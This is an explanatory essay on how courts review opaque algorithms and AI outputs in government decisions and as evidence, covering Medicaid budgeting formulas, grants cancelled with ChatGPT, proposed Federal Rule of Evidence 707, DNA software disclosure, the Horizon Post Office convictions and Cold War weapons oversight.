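In Idaho, secrecy hid flaws in the formula that the state used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When many budgets fell, officials at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A court ordered them to hand it over, and it turned out to be a spreadsheet calculation. Its designers had thrown away about two-thirds of their records because the data were faulty or incomplete. In 2016 a federal court held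 in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. The state had to repair and test it, and to give people better notice and help with appeals.

The problem in Arkansas was also bad design. The program sorted patients into groups by fixed rules, and it cut an amputee's home care because he had no foot problems. Lawyers for the patients found that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes, which the nurses entering the answers could not have known. The patients won in the state courts because Arkansas had adopted the system without proper public notice. This brought quick relief to people who had lost care, but the courts did not have to decide whether the rules were rational. An agency that loses for this reason can sometimes publish the same rules properly and use them again.

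In a West Virginia case, a federal court came closer to asking for reasons. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) recounts how a vendor's secret formula cut a disabled woman's yearly Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to keep living in her family home. The court found a due process violation. The vendor had disclosed neither the factors in the formula nor an "individualized rationale" for the new figure.

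The Houston and West Virginia rulings would have very different effects if applied to a neural network. The Houston teachers wanted to confirm that SAS had done its calculations correctly. A neural network allows that check, because anyone with the weights and the input can recompute the output, as with the nine-number tenant network. But the network does not give a rationale for an individual decision. If courts require only verified arithmetic, agencies can use opaque models as long as they disclose them, but disclosure will not be enough if courts insist on a rationale.

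### The grants that ChatGPT reviewed

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Officials had made the decision with a large language model, and a federal judge in New York later reviewed it in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

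Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had controlled the grant cancellations. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for projects including the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" exhibition. Fox's method marked 1,057 grants as related to DEI.

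The record that the government first gave the court consisted of 27 documents and included none of this. In December 2025 McMahon found that the record contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected" and ordered a fuller search. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and lawyers questioned the officials under oath. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used. He agreed that some of its rationales made no sense.

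The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. Judge McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen it, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. In May 2026, she ruled that the grant cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide whether they were also arbitrary and capricious, because it is unsettled whether her court can hear such claims about cancelled grants.

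*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agencies should treat language models as tools and use them only where an accountable official can meaningfully check the output. Ascher, a lawyer at the group Governing for Impact, also notes that the evidence was unusual because officials rarely write down an unlawful motive, but in this case the prompts and answers recorded it hundreds of times.

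The case was easy in one respect because Fox had put the unlawful criterion in the prompt. Nobody knows why ChatGPT associated Roman law with diversity, but the judge did not need to know. If Fox had instead asked which projects had the least scholarly merit, and ChatGPT had consistently marked down those about Jewish history, the prompt would have contained no obviously unlawful criterion. Equal protection claims generally require proof of intent, so the challengers might have had to rely on the ban on arbitrary action. They would have wanted to resubmit the same descriptions to the same version of ChatGPT, with a different group named in each, to see whether the ratings changed.

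Companies retire old versions of their models, so a challenger may not be able to run that test a year later. An agency that relies on a language model should keep the prompts and outputs, record the exact model version, and arrange with the vendor for later access. The judge's order on the record lends some support to this practice. If the record must include the material that officials considered, it must include their prompts and the model's answers, and a court can send the decision back if they are missing.

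### Courts that required systems open to inspection

Several European courts have gone further and ruled that governments may use a system only if someone can inspect it, though the courts differ on who that must be.

In Germany's 2005 national election, about two million people voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The physicist Ulrich Wiesner and his father complained that voters could not see whether the machines counted correctly. In March 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court agreed. It held that because elections must be public, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably and without special technical knowledge. Official tests of sample machines could not replace this check by citizens. The court did not annul the election, since nobody had shown that the machines had miscounted.

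These voting machines ran conventional software that an expert could have read, so the obstacles to checking them were secrecy and the need for expertise. The court would not accept an expert's word in place of the voter's own check, so a neural network could not count votes on its own in a German election. However, the court based this strict rule on the special role of elections, and a similar rule for every public decision would prohibit most tax software.

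France's Constitutional Council requires government agencies to understand any algorithm that they rely on alone to make decisions about individuals. In June 2018 it approved a law allowing more such decisions, on the understanding that the agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. An agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It also may not rely solely on one whose workings it has to keep secret.

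The ban on self-revising algorithms is narrower than it seems, because a neural network trained on past cases does not change its rules while in use if the agency fixes its weights after training. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle, because the agency's own engineers may be unable to explain in detail how the network handled one person's file. But both conditions apply only if the algorithm decides alone, so, as with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, an agency may try to avoid them by having a person sign the decision.

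The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to link data from several public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. The challengers suspected that it used deep learning. The government said that the model was simple, but would not disclose it or the risk indicators. The District Court of The Hague could not inspect the system itself, and said in February 2020 that it could not tell who was right. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the program worked and the people it flagged were not automatically told. The government did not appeal.

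The SyRI ruling is the clearest example of a court resolving doubts about an algorithm against the government. The government had not given the judges enough information to rule out that SyRI discriminated or made too many mistakes, which was decisive for such an intrusive system. The judges did not find that it actually did either. Under the same reasoning, a government might also lose if it was unable, rather than unwilling, to explain its model.

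Spain's Supreme Court extended inspection to the public. A program called BOSCO checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts sided with it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code.

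An order to disclose the source code is an effective remedy for BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are in published regulations and a programmer can compare them with the code to find the line that is wrong. The same order for a neural network would give Civio a file of weights. Civio could usefully run test cases through the network, but reading the weights would not show whether it followed the regulations.

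### Whether judges should demand explanations

American courts have no general rule like the French one, so much depends on what judges ask for. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Ashley Deeks argued that judges should demand explanations and decide case by case what counts as a good one. This would give developers a reason to build tools that satisfy courts. For a regulation, an agency might disclose its data, the type of model and its error rate. For a decision about one person, it might show which changes in the facts would have changed the result. Deeks also suggested that judges could defer less to an agency that bought its model, because the prediction would then rest on the vendor's expertise rather than its own.

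According to Deeks, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that administrative law does not require anything close to full transparency and that courts already defer to agencies on complex modelling. An agency can usually defend an algorithm by showing that it performs as intended and serves a justified objective. Supreme Court precedent supports this view. The Court said in 1983 that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". But the legal scholar Danielle Citron worries that judges cannot meaningfully review a decision if they cannot see the rules that produced it.

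Coglianese and Lehr's position works well for forecasts. If an agency uses a neural network to predict the size of a fish population, it can compare past predictions with later counts, and a judge can understand the error rate without understanding the network. But good performance does not show whether a model relied on factors the law excludes. Suppose a benefits agency may not consider nationality when it looks for fraud, and a model becomes more accurate by inferring nationality from names and addresses. The agency could truthfully say that the model performs as intended, even though the improvement would come from breaking the law.

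One part of Deeks's proposal is out of date. She hoped that a second, readable model could approximate the first closely enough to show how it reached its results. Researchers have since found that explanation methods often contradict each other, so if a judge simply asks for an explanation, the agency can choose the most flattering one. A judge would do better to ask a narrow question, such as whether the agency would have stopped this person's benefit if the file had shown a different nationality, and have an expert answer it by running the agency's model. Deeks proposed a similar test for defendants, who could check whether a risk score would change if they were ten years older or had one fewer arrest.

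### Whether human officials are any easier to inspect

An obvious objection is that nobody can observe an official's reasoning either. An EPA administrator might choose a limit of 9 to save industry money and then sign a memo that justifies it by citing asthma. Courts rarely investigate such motives. Since the 1940s the Supreme Court has discouraged judges from questioning officials about their thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. If courts accept a memo as an official's explanation, it may seem unfair to require more of a model.

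Salem responds in The Regulatory Review that the way courts deal with hidden human motives does not carry over to AI. Courts review the agency's procedures instead of those motives, checking, for example, whether it took comments and answered them. They do so out of necessity, because somebody has to decide and people are imperfect, but an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, have job protections that let them speak candidly, and work under laws that protect whistleblowers and give the public access to documents.

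The argument from necessity is weaker than the argument about safeguards. An agency can avoid AI, but if its caseworkers make twice as many mistakes as a model would, that choice harms claimants. The humanities grants illustrate the argument about safeguards. The acting chairman objected by email to cancelling some of the grants. Staff wrote to grantees that DOGE, not the agency, had made the decision. Fox admitted under oath that he and his colleague had used their own subjective judgement to label some projects "Craziest Grants". None of this saved the grants at the time, but it later formed much of the evidence that persuaded the judge. ChatGPT produced a rationale for each grant it flagged but left no similar record of dissent.

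Jon Kleinberg, Cass Sunstein and two co-authors argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can run the same file through a model repeatedly, changing only the surname, whereas a caseworker can't forget a file and decide it again. This may be the best reason not to ban opaque models from government altogether. But challengers can run such a test only if the agency has kept the model and lets them use it, and neither Eric Loomis nor the Houston teachers could run one.

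Appeals also correct fewer mistakes when the caseworker and the official who hears the appeal rely on the same model. Suppose caseworkers overlook a decisive medical fact in 10% of files, and the appeal official has an independent 10% chance of overlooking it too. After the appeal, the mistake remains in 1% of files. If both officials instead rely on a model that misses the fact in 10% of files, the mistake remains in all of those files. To protect due process, a court could require the appeal official to read the file without seeing the model's answer.

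## Model outputs and trade secrets as evidence in court

In an ordinary trial, unlike in judicial review, a model's output can serve much like a witness's testimony. A prosecutor may offer a face-recognition match to show that the defendant was at the scene, or a company may offer a program's calculation of how much money is missing. The judge must decide whether the output is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The other side needs material to challenge it, but most of that material usually belongs to a company that regards it as a trade secret.

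### The test for expert evidence

American federal courts have no special test for models. The closest is the test for expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993) the Supreme Court suggested five questions about a method: whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it.

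Suppose a neural network compares a blurred image from a car park with a million police photographs and reports that it matches the defendant.

Testing is the easiest requirement to meet. A laboratory can run the network on thousands of pairs of photographs whose correct answers are already known, without understanding its weights. But good results on passport photographs are weak evidence of how accurate the network is on a blurred image taken at night.

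Peer review is harder because reviewers of a published paper judge its experiments and the system's general design, while the police may be using a later version with different weights. Outsiders have very little to review if the vendor doesn't let them run its product.

An error rate can mislead a jury even when it is correct. Suppose a face recognition network wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of a million photographs would then produce about ten false matches. Even if the culprit's photograph is in the collection and the network always finds it, only about one match in eleven would be right. If the police had arrested the defendant on other evidence and compared only the defendant's photograph, the same error rate would make a match very strong evidence.

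Standards for a face-recognition system would cover image quality, the score that counts as a match and the software version. Standards for a language model would also have to cover the prompt and the number of attempts, since someone could ask ten times and submit only the most useful answer to the court.

Whether facial recognition evidence passes the general acceptance test for admissibility depends on what the judge thinks the field has to accept. Engineers agree that neural networks are good at recognising faces, but also that nobody can fully explain a particular match.

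Opacity matters most for the last part of Rule 702, which requires reliable application to the facts of the case. A fingerprint examiner can point to the ridges that led to a conclusion. In *Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word, and a neural network's output without an explanation is close to that. The side offering it can do little more than show statistically that the network is usually right about similar images.

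The *Daubert* court could accept a flexible test because it expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions to expose weak testimony. Nobody can cross-examine a face-recognition network, and a language model's explanation of its answer might be made up. However, an opponent who can run the network has a partial substitute for cross-examination. The defence could brighten the image, crop it, or remove the defendant's photograph from the database and see who matches next. The jury should know if a stranger scores almost as high as the defendant.

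When a human expert relies on AI, the ordinary safeguards still apply, because the other side can ask what the expert typed and checked. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help write his report.

### Proposed Rule 707

The safeguards are much less certain if nobody calls an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who presents a face-recognition result but only "pressed the button" to get it. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to this witness. Another rule lets a party authenticate a computer's output with a written certificate, but the certificate does not show that the output is correct.

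The committee had been studying AI since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. In May 2025 it recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that was offered without an expert but would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had given it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

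Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* described AI evidence as one of the "especially contentious topics" among about a dozen changes to court rules then under consideration. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, many of which objected to the definition. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers and usually opposes business groups, made a similar complaint. It warned that the term would cover location data, surveillance footage and electronic health records, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Critics also thought the exemption for simple instruments would cause endless argument about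 which instruments were simple.

Other commenters disagreed about whether courts needed a rule at all. The American Bar Association said the proposed rule was redundant because the rules on experts already covered sophisticated computer analysis. The New York City Bar Association replied that the rules on authentication do not catch hidden errors or bias in an algorithm. It and the American Civil Liberties Union both told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, saying that AI outputs often function like expert testimony.

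The Washington Legal Foundation raised a more worrying objection in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), arguing that the text of proposed Rule 707 would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A party that had always hired an expert might read the rule as permission to stop. The committee later wrote in a draft note that it did not intend to encourage parties to choose AI evidence over live experts. Parties may already be able to offer AI evidence without an expert, since Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody calls one. Rejecting Rule 707 would not prevent this, and would leave such evidence without a clear test of reliability.

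### The revised draft and the October meeting

On 7 May 2026 the committee reviewed a new version, which replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and required advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

The draft note to judges says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The note also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether the tests resembled the case, and whether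 independent evaluators and the opposing party can access the system.

This is a sensible compromise for face recognition, where a laboratory can measure error rates on images like the one in dispute. It would exclude a language model's identification of a culprit from a police file, because nobody has a large set of similar files with known answers. But the new definition may be too broad, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which could include the spreadsheet that Idaho used to set care budgets.

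The draft would not solve the problem of cross-examination either. The judge would hear the expert before trial, but the party could then present the output to the jury without calling an expert. Lawyers for Civil Justice asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone could meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The committee answered that the opponent could bring its own data and experts, and that the judge should consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes. Such a warning has the same weakness as the warnings on COMPAS reports in *Loomis*.

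The committee wanted to hear from technology experts first, so it decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and recommended no action for now in its report to the parent committee's June meeting. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, described this as agreeing to "dramatically delay action".

The experts met in Boston on 15 October, starting with a panel on deepfakes, or fabricated recordings and images, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). Deepfakes raise a different question from Rule 707 because the party offering one does not admit that AI made it. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Yet of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January, only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a recording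 or image as a deepfake, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned.

Neither proposal has become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. The revised Rule 707 would need another round of public comment, then approval from the judiciary and the Supreme Court, then a waiting period in Congress, so it probably couldn't take effect before 2029.

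The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating AI outputs as hearsay. A witness generally cannot repeat what another person said out of court to prove that it was true. But Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports his finding that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Extending the definition of hearsay to AI would stop the officer, unless an existing exception applied. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the absent speaker.

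Bellin's proposal has the advantage of excluding such testimony by default, without a hearing on how ChatGPT works. It would help less with a serious face-recognition system. A judge deciding whether to make an exception for a trustworthy output would have to ask how often the system is wrong, as Rule 707 would have required.

### Source code in a murder case

Even a good test of reliability is of little use to a defendant who cannot examine the system. *State v. Pickett*, decided by a New Jersey appeal court in February 2021, is the leading example. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Items that police recovered, including a ski mask, carried DNA from several people, and the mixture was too complex for the usual methods. The state turned to TrueAllele, a program owned by the company Cybergenetics, which calculates a likelihood ratio:

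LR = P(DNA data if the defendant contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person did)

A ratio of one million means the data would be a million times more probable if the defendant had contributed than if he had not, which is different from million-to-one odds of guilt. The ratio also depends on choices that people wrote into the program, such as how it treats faint signals and how many contributors it assumes. In a 2016 murder case in northern New York, TrueAllele found no statistical support for linking the defendant to a DNA sample, while a rival program, STRmix, linked him to it.

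Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms, including a ban on any notes not written by hand and a $1 million liability if the reviewer mishandled its secrets. The program had about 170,000 lines, and its creator estimated that a reviewer could read ten lines an hour. At that rate, reading it all would take about eight and a half years of full-time work.

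The trial judge refused the request, but the appeal court ordered the state to provide the code and related documents under a protective order. It held that a defendant must show a particular need for such material. It said judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert, how specific the request is, how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and any other facts particular to the case. Cybergenetics had cited many validation studies, but the court thought these could not establish that the program carried out its stated method correctly, since programs written by people contain mistakes.

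A defence expert had already found such a mistake in New York City's own DNA software. Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered the software disclosed to a defendant in 2016, and the expert discovered that it left some data out of its calculations. The published descriptions of the method had not mentioned this.

### What to ask for when the system is a neural network

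The order in *Pickett* was valuable because people had written TrueAllele's method into its code. A trained network's source code, by contrast, consists largely of general instructions to multiply, add and pass numbers on. The nine-number tenant network would need about ten lines, and with different weights the same ten lines could produce a decision to accept the applicant.

Source code can still reveal mistakes in the software around the model. A program might feed it the wrong column of data, or turn a score of 0.59 into a refusal when the limit is 0.60. But to challenge the output itself, a lawyer should ask for the means to run the exact version used in the case, the validation results for individual test cases, a record of how the input was prepared, and the company's list of known faults. This takes more than the black-box access some vendors would prefer to give, but it seldom requires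 a copy of the weights.

A protective order, one of the three main ways courts protect a company's secrets, restricts who may see material and what they may do with it. Typically, only the lawyers and their experts can see it, on a computer without an internet connection, and they have to return or destroy everything afterwards. For a large model, the order could let the defence run tests on the company's servers. It should forbid the company to read the tests or pass them to the prosecution, because a list of queries would reveal what the defence planned to argue.

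A judge can also appoint an expert. Federal judges have had this power under Rule 706 since 1975 but seldom use it. The expert works for neither side, and both sides can question them. This greatly helps a defendant who could not afford a specialist. But if the expert overlooks a fault, the parties may have nobody else who would notice it.

The third method is private inspection, in which the judge reads the material without showing it to the other side. It works well for deciding whether an email contains a trade secret, and EU law provides a similar route for disputes about credit scores. But private inspection is a poor way to evaluate a neural network, because a judge alone would learn nothing from a file of weights. Even a clear table of test results needs to be read by someone with a motive to look for the groups in which the model did badly.

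All these methods assume that the company has been honest about what it holds. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, the plaintiffs asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its training data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In another copyright case, Meta disclosed that it had trained a model on just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs had noticed because nine was implausibly low. They might have had no reason to doubt the disclosure if Meta had named 900 issues and left out another 900.

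### The UnitedHealth litigation

A claimant sometimes needs no evidence from inside the model. In November 2023 the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict. This program predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of earlier patients. One of the men, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after a few weeks, and his family paid about $150,000 over the following year.

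The families allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. The program's error rate can't be inferred from the 90% figure alone, because the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so mistakes may be much less common among the other 9,980 refusals, but if even a tenth of those were mistaken, almost 1,000 people would have been wrongly refused.

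In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families proceed with a breach of contract claim because the insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The main factual question was therefore who made the decisions, rather than how nH Predict calculated a number of days.

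This made the company's records more useful than the program's weights. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents about the tool. Instructions to staff could show whether they were allowed to depart from its predictions. If case files showed that employees approved care for longer than predicted in only 1% of cases, the families would have good evidence that the predictions determined coverage in practice. If employees did so in 40% of cases, UnitedHealth's description would look much more accurate. A jury could follow either argument without hearing about neural networks.

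### The presumption behind the Horizon convictions

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, largely on evidence from an accounting program called Horizon. The program, supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was conventional software, which its engineers could read and correct.

A 1984 statute required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, found this burdensome and often impractical for complex systems. Parliament repealed the requirement from April 2000, as the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

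Under this rule, a defendant in theory needed only some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to prove that the computer was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence, and the Post Office often brought the prosecutions itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data before her trial and did not get it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

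In a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The judge relied heavily on Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss.

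A 2024 Act quashed most of the remaining convictions but left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice invited evidence from January to April 2025 on whether to change it. The ministry was inclined to leave ordinary digital material, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, out of scope and concentrate on evidence generated by software. The American committee had trouble drawing much the same distinction. The consultation did not commit the government to a particular replacement.

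Horizon should also make courts wary of treating long use as proof that a system is reliable. It processed an enormous number of transactions correctly, but a program that handles a million transactions a day and gets one in a million wrong still makes 365 mistakes a year. The people who complain will all be customers or staff with unusual results. If a court dismisses each complaint because the system is nearly always right, it will reject the true complaints along with the rest.

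### Who bears the uncertainty

The burden of proof determines who loses when a court cannot tell what happened. Suppose 100 branch managers have unexplained shortfalls. In 70 cases the manager took the money and in 30 a software error caused the shortfall, but the court cannot tell which are which. If it presumes that the software worked, it convicts all 100 managers, including the 30 who are innocent. If the prosecution has to prove that the software worked and cannot, the court acquits everyone, including the 70 who took the money.

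But the rule also affects how much the court finds out. Suppose the prosecutor could obtain logs that would settle 90 of the 100 cases. Under the presumption, the prosecutor can win without looking for them. If the prosecution bears the burden, the prosecutor has to produce the logs, and only 10 cases remain uncertain. This is the strongest reason for putting the burden on the party that controls or chose the system, since that party can usually reduce the opacity most easily.

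The committee's draft rule on deepfakes has two stages, like the British presumption. The challenger must first offer enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and the other side must then show that the item is probably genuine. That seems reasonable for a video, because a challenger may be able to point to missing data in the file or prove that they were elsewhere. If the rule were applied to the output of a secret model, the challenger would need evidence about a system they cannot inspect, as in the Horizon cases. Rule 707 would have placed the burden on the party offering the output from the start.

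A burden also works only if courts hold missing records against a party. Under the federal civil rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party only if that party meant to keep them from its opponent. A company that retired a model on its normal schedule would usually avoid that instruction. The judge can order lesser measures to cure the harm, but only if the company should have been preserving the model because it expected a lawsuit. A claimant's lawyer should therefore send a written demand to preserve the model, prompts and logs before doing almost anything else.

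Placing the burden on the party that offers a model's output can also hurt defendants, who sometimes have useful machine evidence of their own. Suppose a face-recognition system shows that the man in the video was somebody else. Under the revised Rule 707, the defendant would ordinarily have to pay an expert to explain the system before the jury could hear the result, even if the police had bought the system and used it in hundreds of other cases. A fairer rule would let a defendant rely on the police's own validation records unless the prosecution gave a reason to doubt them.

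## How civilian officials oversaw complex weapons, 1960–1992

During and just after the Cold War, American presidents and Congress had great difficulty judging complex weapons, because the people who understood a weapon best usually wanted to buy it or keep it. They had this difficulty despite their powers to investigate. A president can send an adviser to look at almost anything the armed forces own, and Congress can order a study or refuse funding, whereas a branch manager accused on computer evidence could not make the Post Office hand over its logs.

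| Episode | What civilians could not judge | Whom they relied on | What corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war plan, 1960 | How many weapons the plan needed | The Air Force command that would deliver most of them | Very little until the late 1970s |
| Missile defence software, 1985–88 | Whether a program would work in its first real battle | Advisers to the programme | An adviser's resignation, then a study for Congress |
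| Sergeant York gun and Bradley vehicle, 1982–86 | Whether they would survive and succeed in combat | The Army and its contractors | Realistic tests under independent supervision |
| Patriot missile, 1991–92 | Whether it had hit anything | The Army's Patriot office and the manufacturer | Congressional auditors and outside physicists |

### The nuclear war plan of 1960

In the 1950s the Air Force, Navy and Army each planned their own nuclear strikes, and often chose the same targets. President Eisenhower wanted one plan, and in August 1960 his defence secretary gave the work to a new staff at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, near Omaha, Nebraska. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, directed the staff. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, suggest that SAC's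 powerful computers were a significant reason for choosing Omaha. Navy officers investigated in October and concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5% of its targeting work.

The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan. Under the plan, a full US first strike would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The historian Fred Kaplan, who saw some of the files, put the expected deaths at 285 million.

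Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, but he could not tell whether the plan needed so many weapons. In November he sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to find out. Power cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from the president. According to George Rathjens, one of Kistiakowsky's assistants, the Navy had helped bring about the visit because it feared that the Air Force would use the plan to win a larger share of the budget.

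SAC's briefers stressed that the plan was objective and that machines had done much of the calculation. Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that so many steps depended on human judgement that the calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". For two important parts of the plan, the staff had worked out an answer on the computer and then redone the work by judgement, so the computer's answer made no difference. It was more useful to ask who had chosen what the machines should aim for than to ask whether they were accurate, as a civilian who believed the briefing might have done.

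Much of the excess came from one such choice, the probability of destroying each target. If every weapon has a chance p of getting through and destroying its target, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, the number needed to reach a probability P is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. Suppose p is 60%. A planner who wants a 90% chance of success needs three weapons, and one who wants 97% needs four. On average 2.4 of the four would arrive. The guidance from Washington asked for a 90% chance of severe damage to the most important military targets. Rathjens recalled that Omaha treated such figures as a minimum, and the Navy found that the plan aimed for 97% assurance at 202 targets.

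In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that raising the goal from 90% to 99% would double the forces required and lowering it to 70% would halve them. The formula gives almost the same ratios whatever the value of p, because ln 0.01 is exactly twice ln 0.1 and ln 0.3 is about half of it. A percentage that looked like a technical detail therefore determined how many bombers and missiles the country would have to buy.

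Rathjens found a way to judge the result without following the method. As he recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986), he asked for an atlas while in Omaha and picked the Soviet city that most resembled Hiroshima. The plan assigned it four weapons. The largest was about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and each of the others exceeded a megaton. The plan assigned so much force partly because the planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation.

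General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, found a different fault without doing any arithmetic. When a chart at one briefing showed tens of millions of Chinese deaths, he asked whether the United States could leave China out if China was not fighting. According to Kaplan, Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan".

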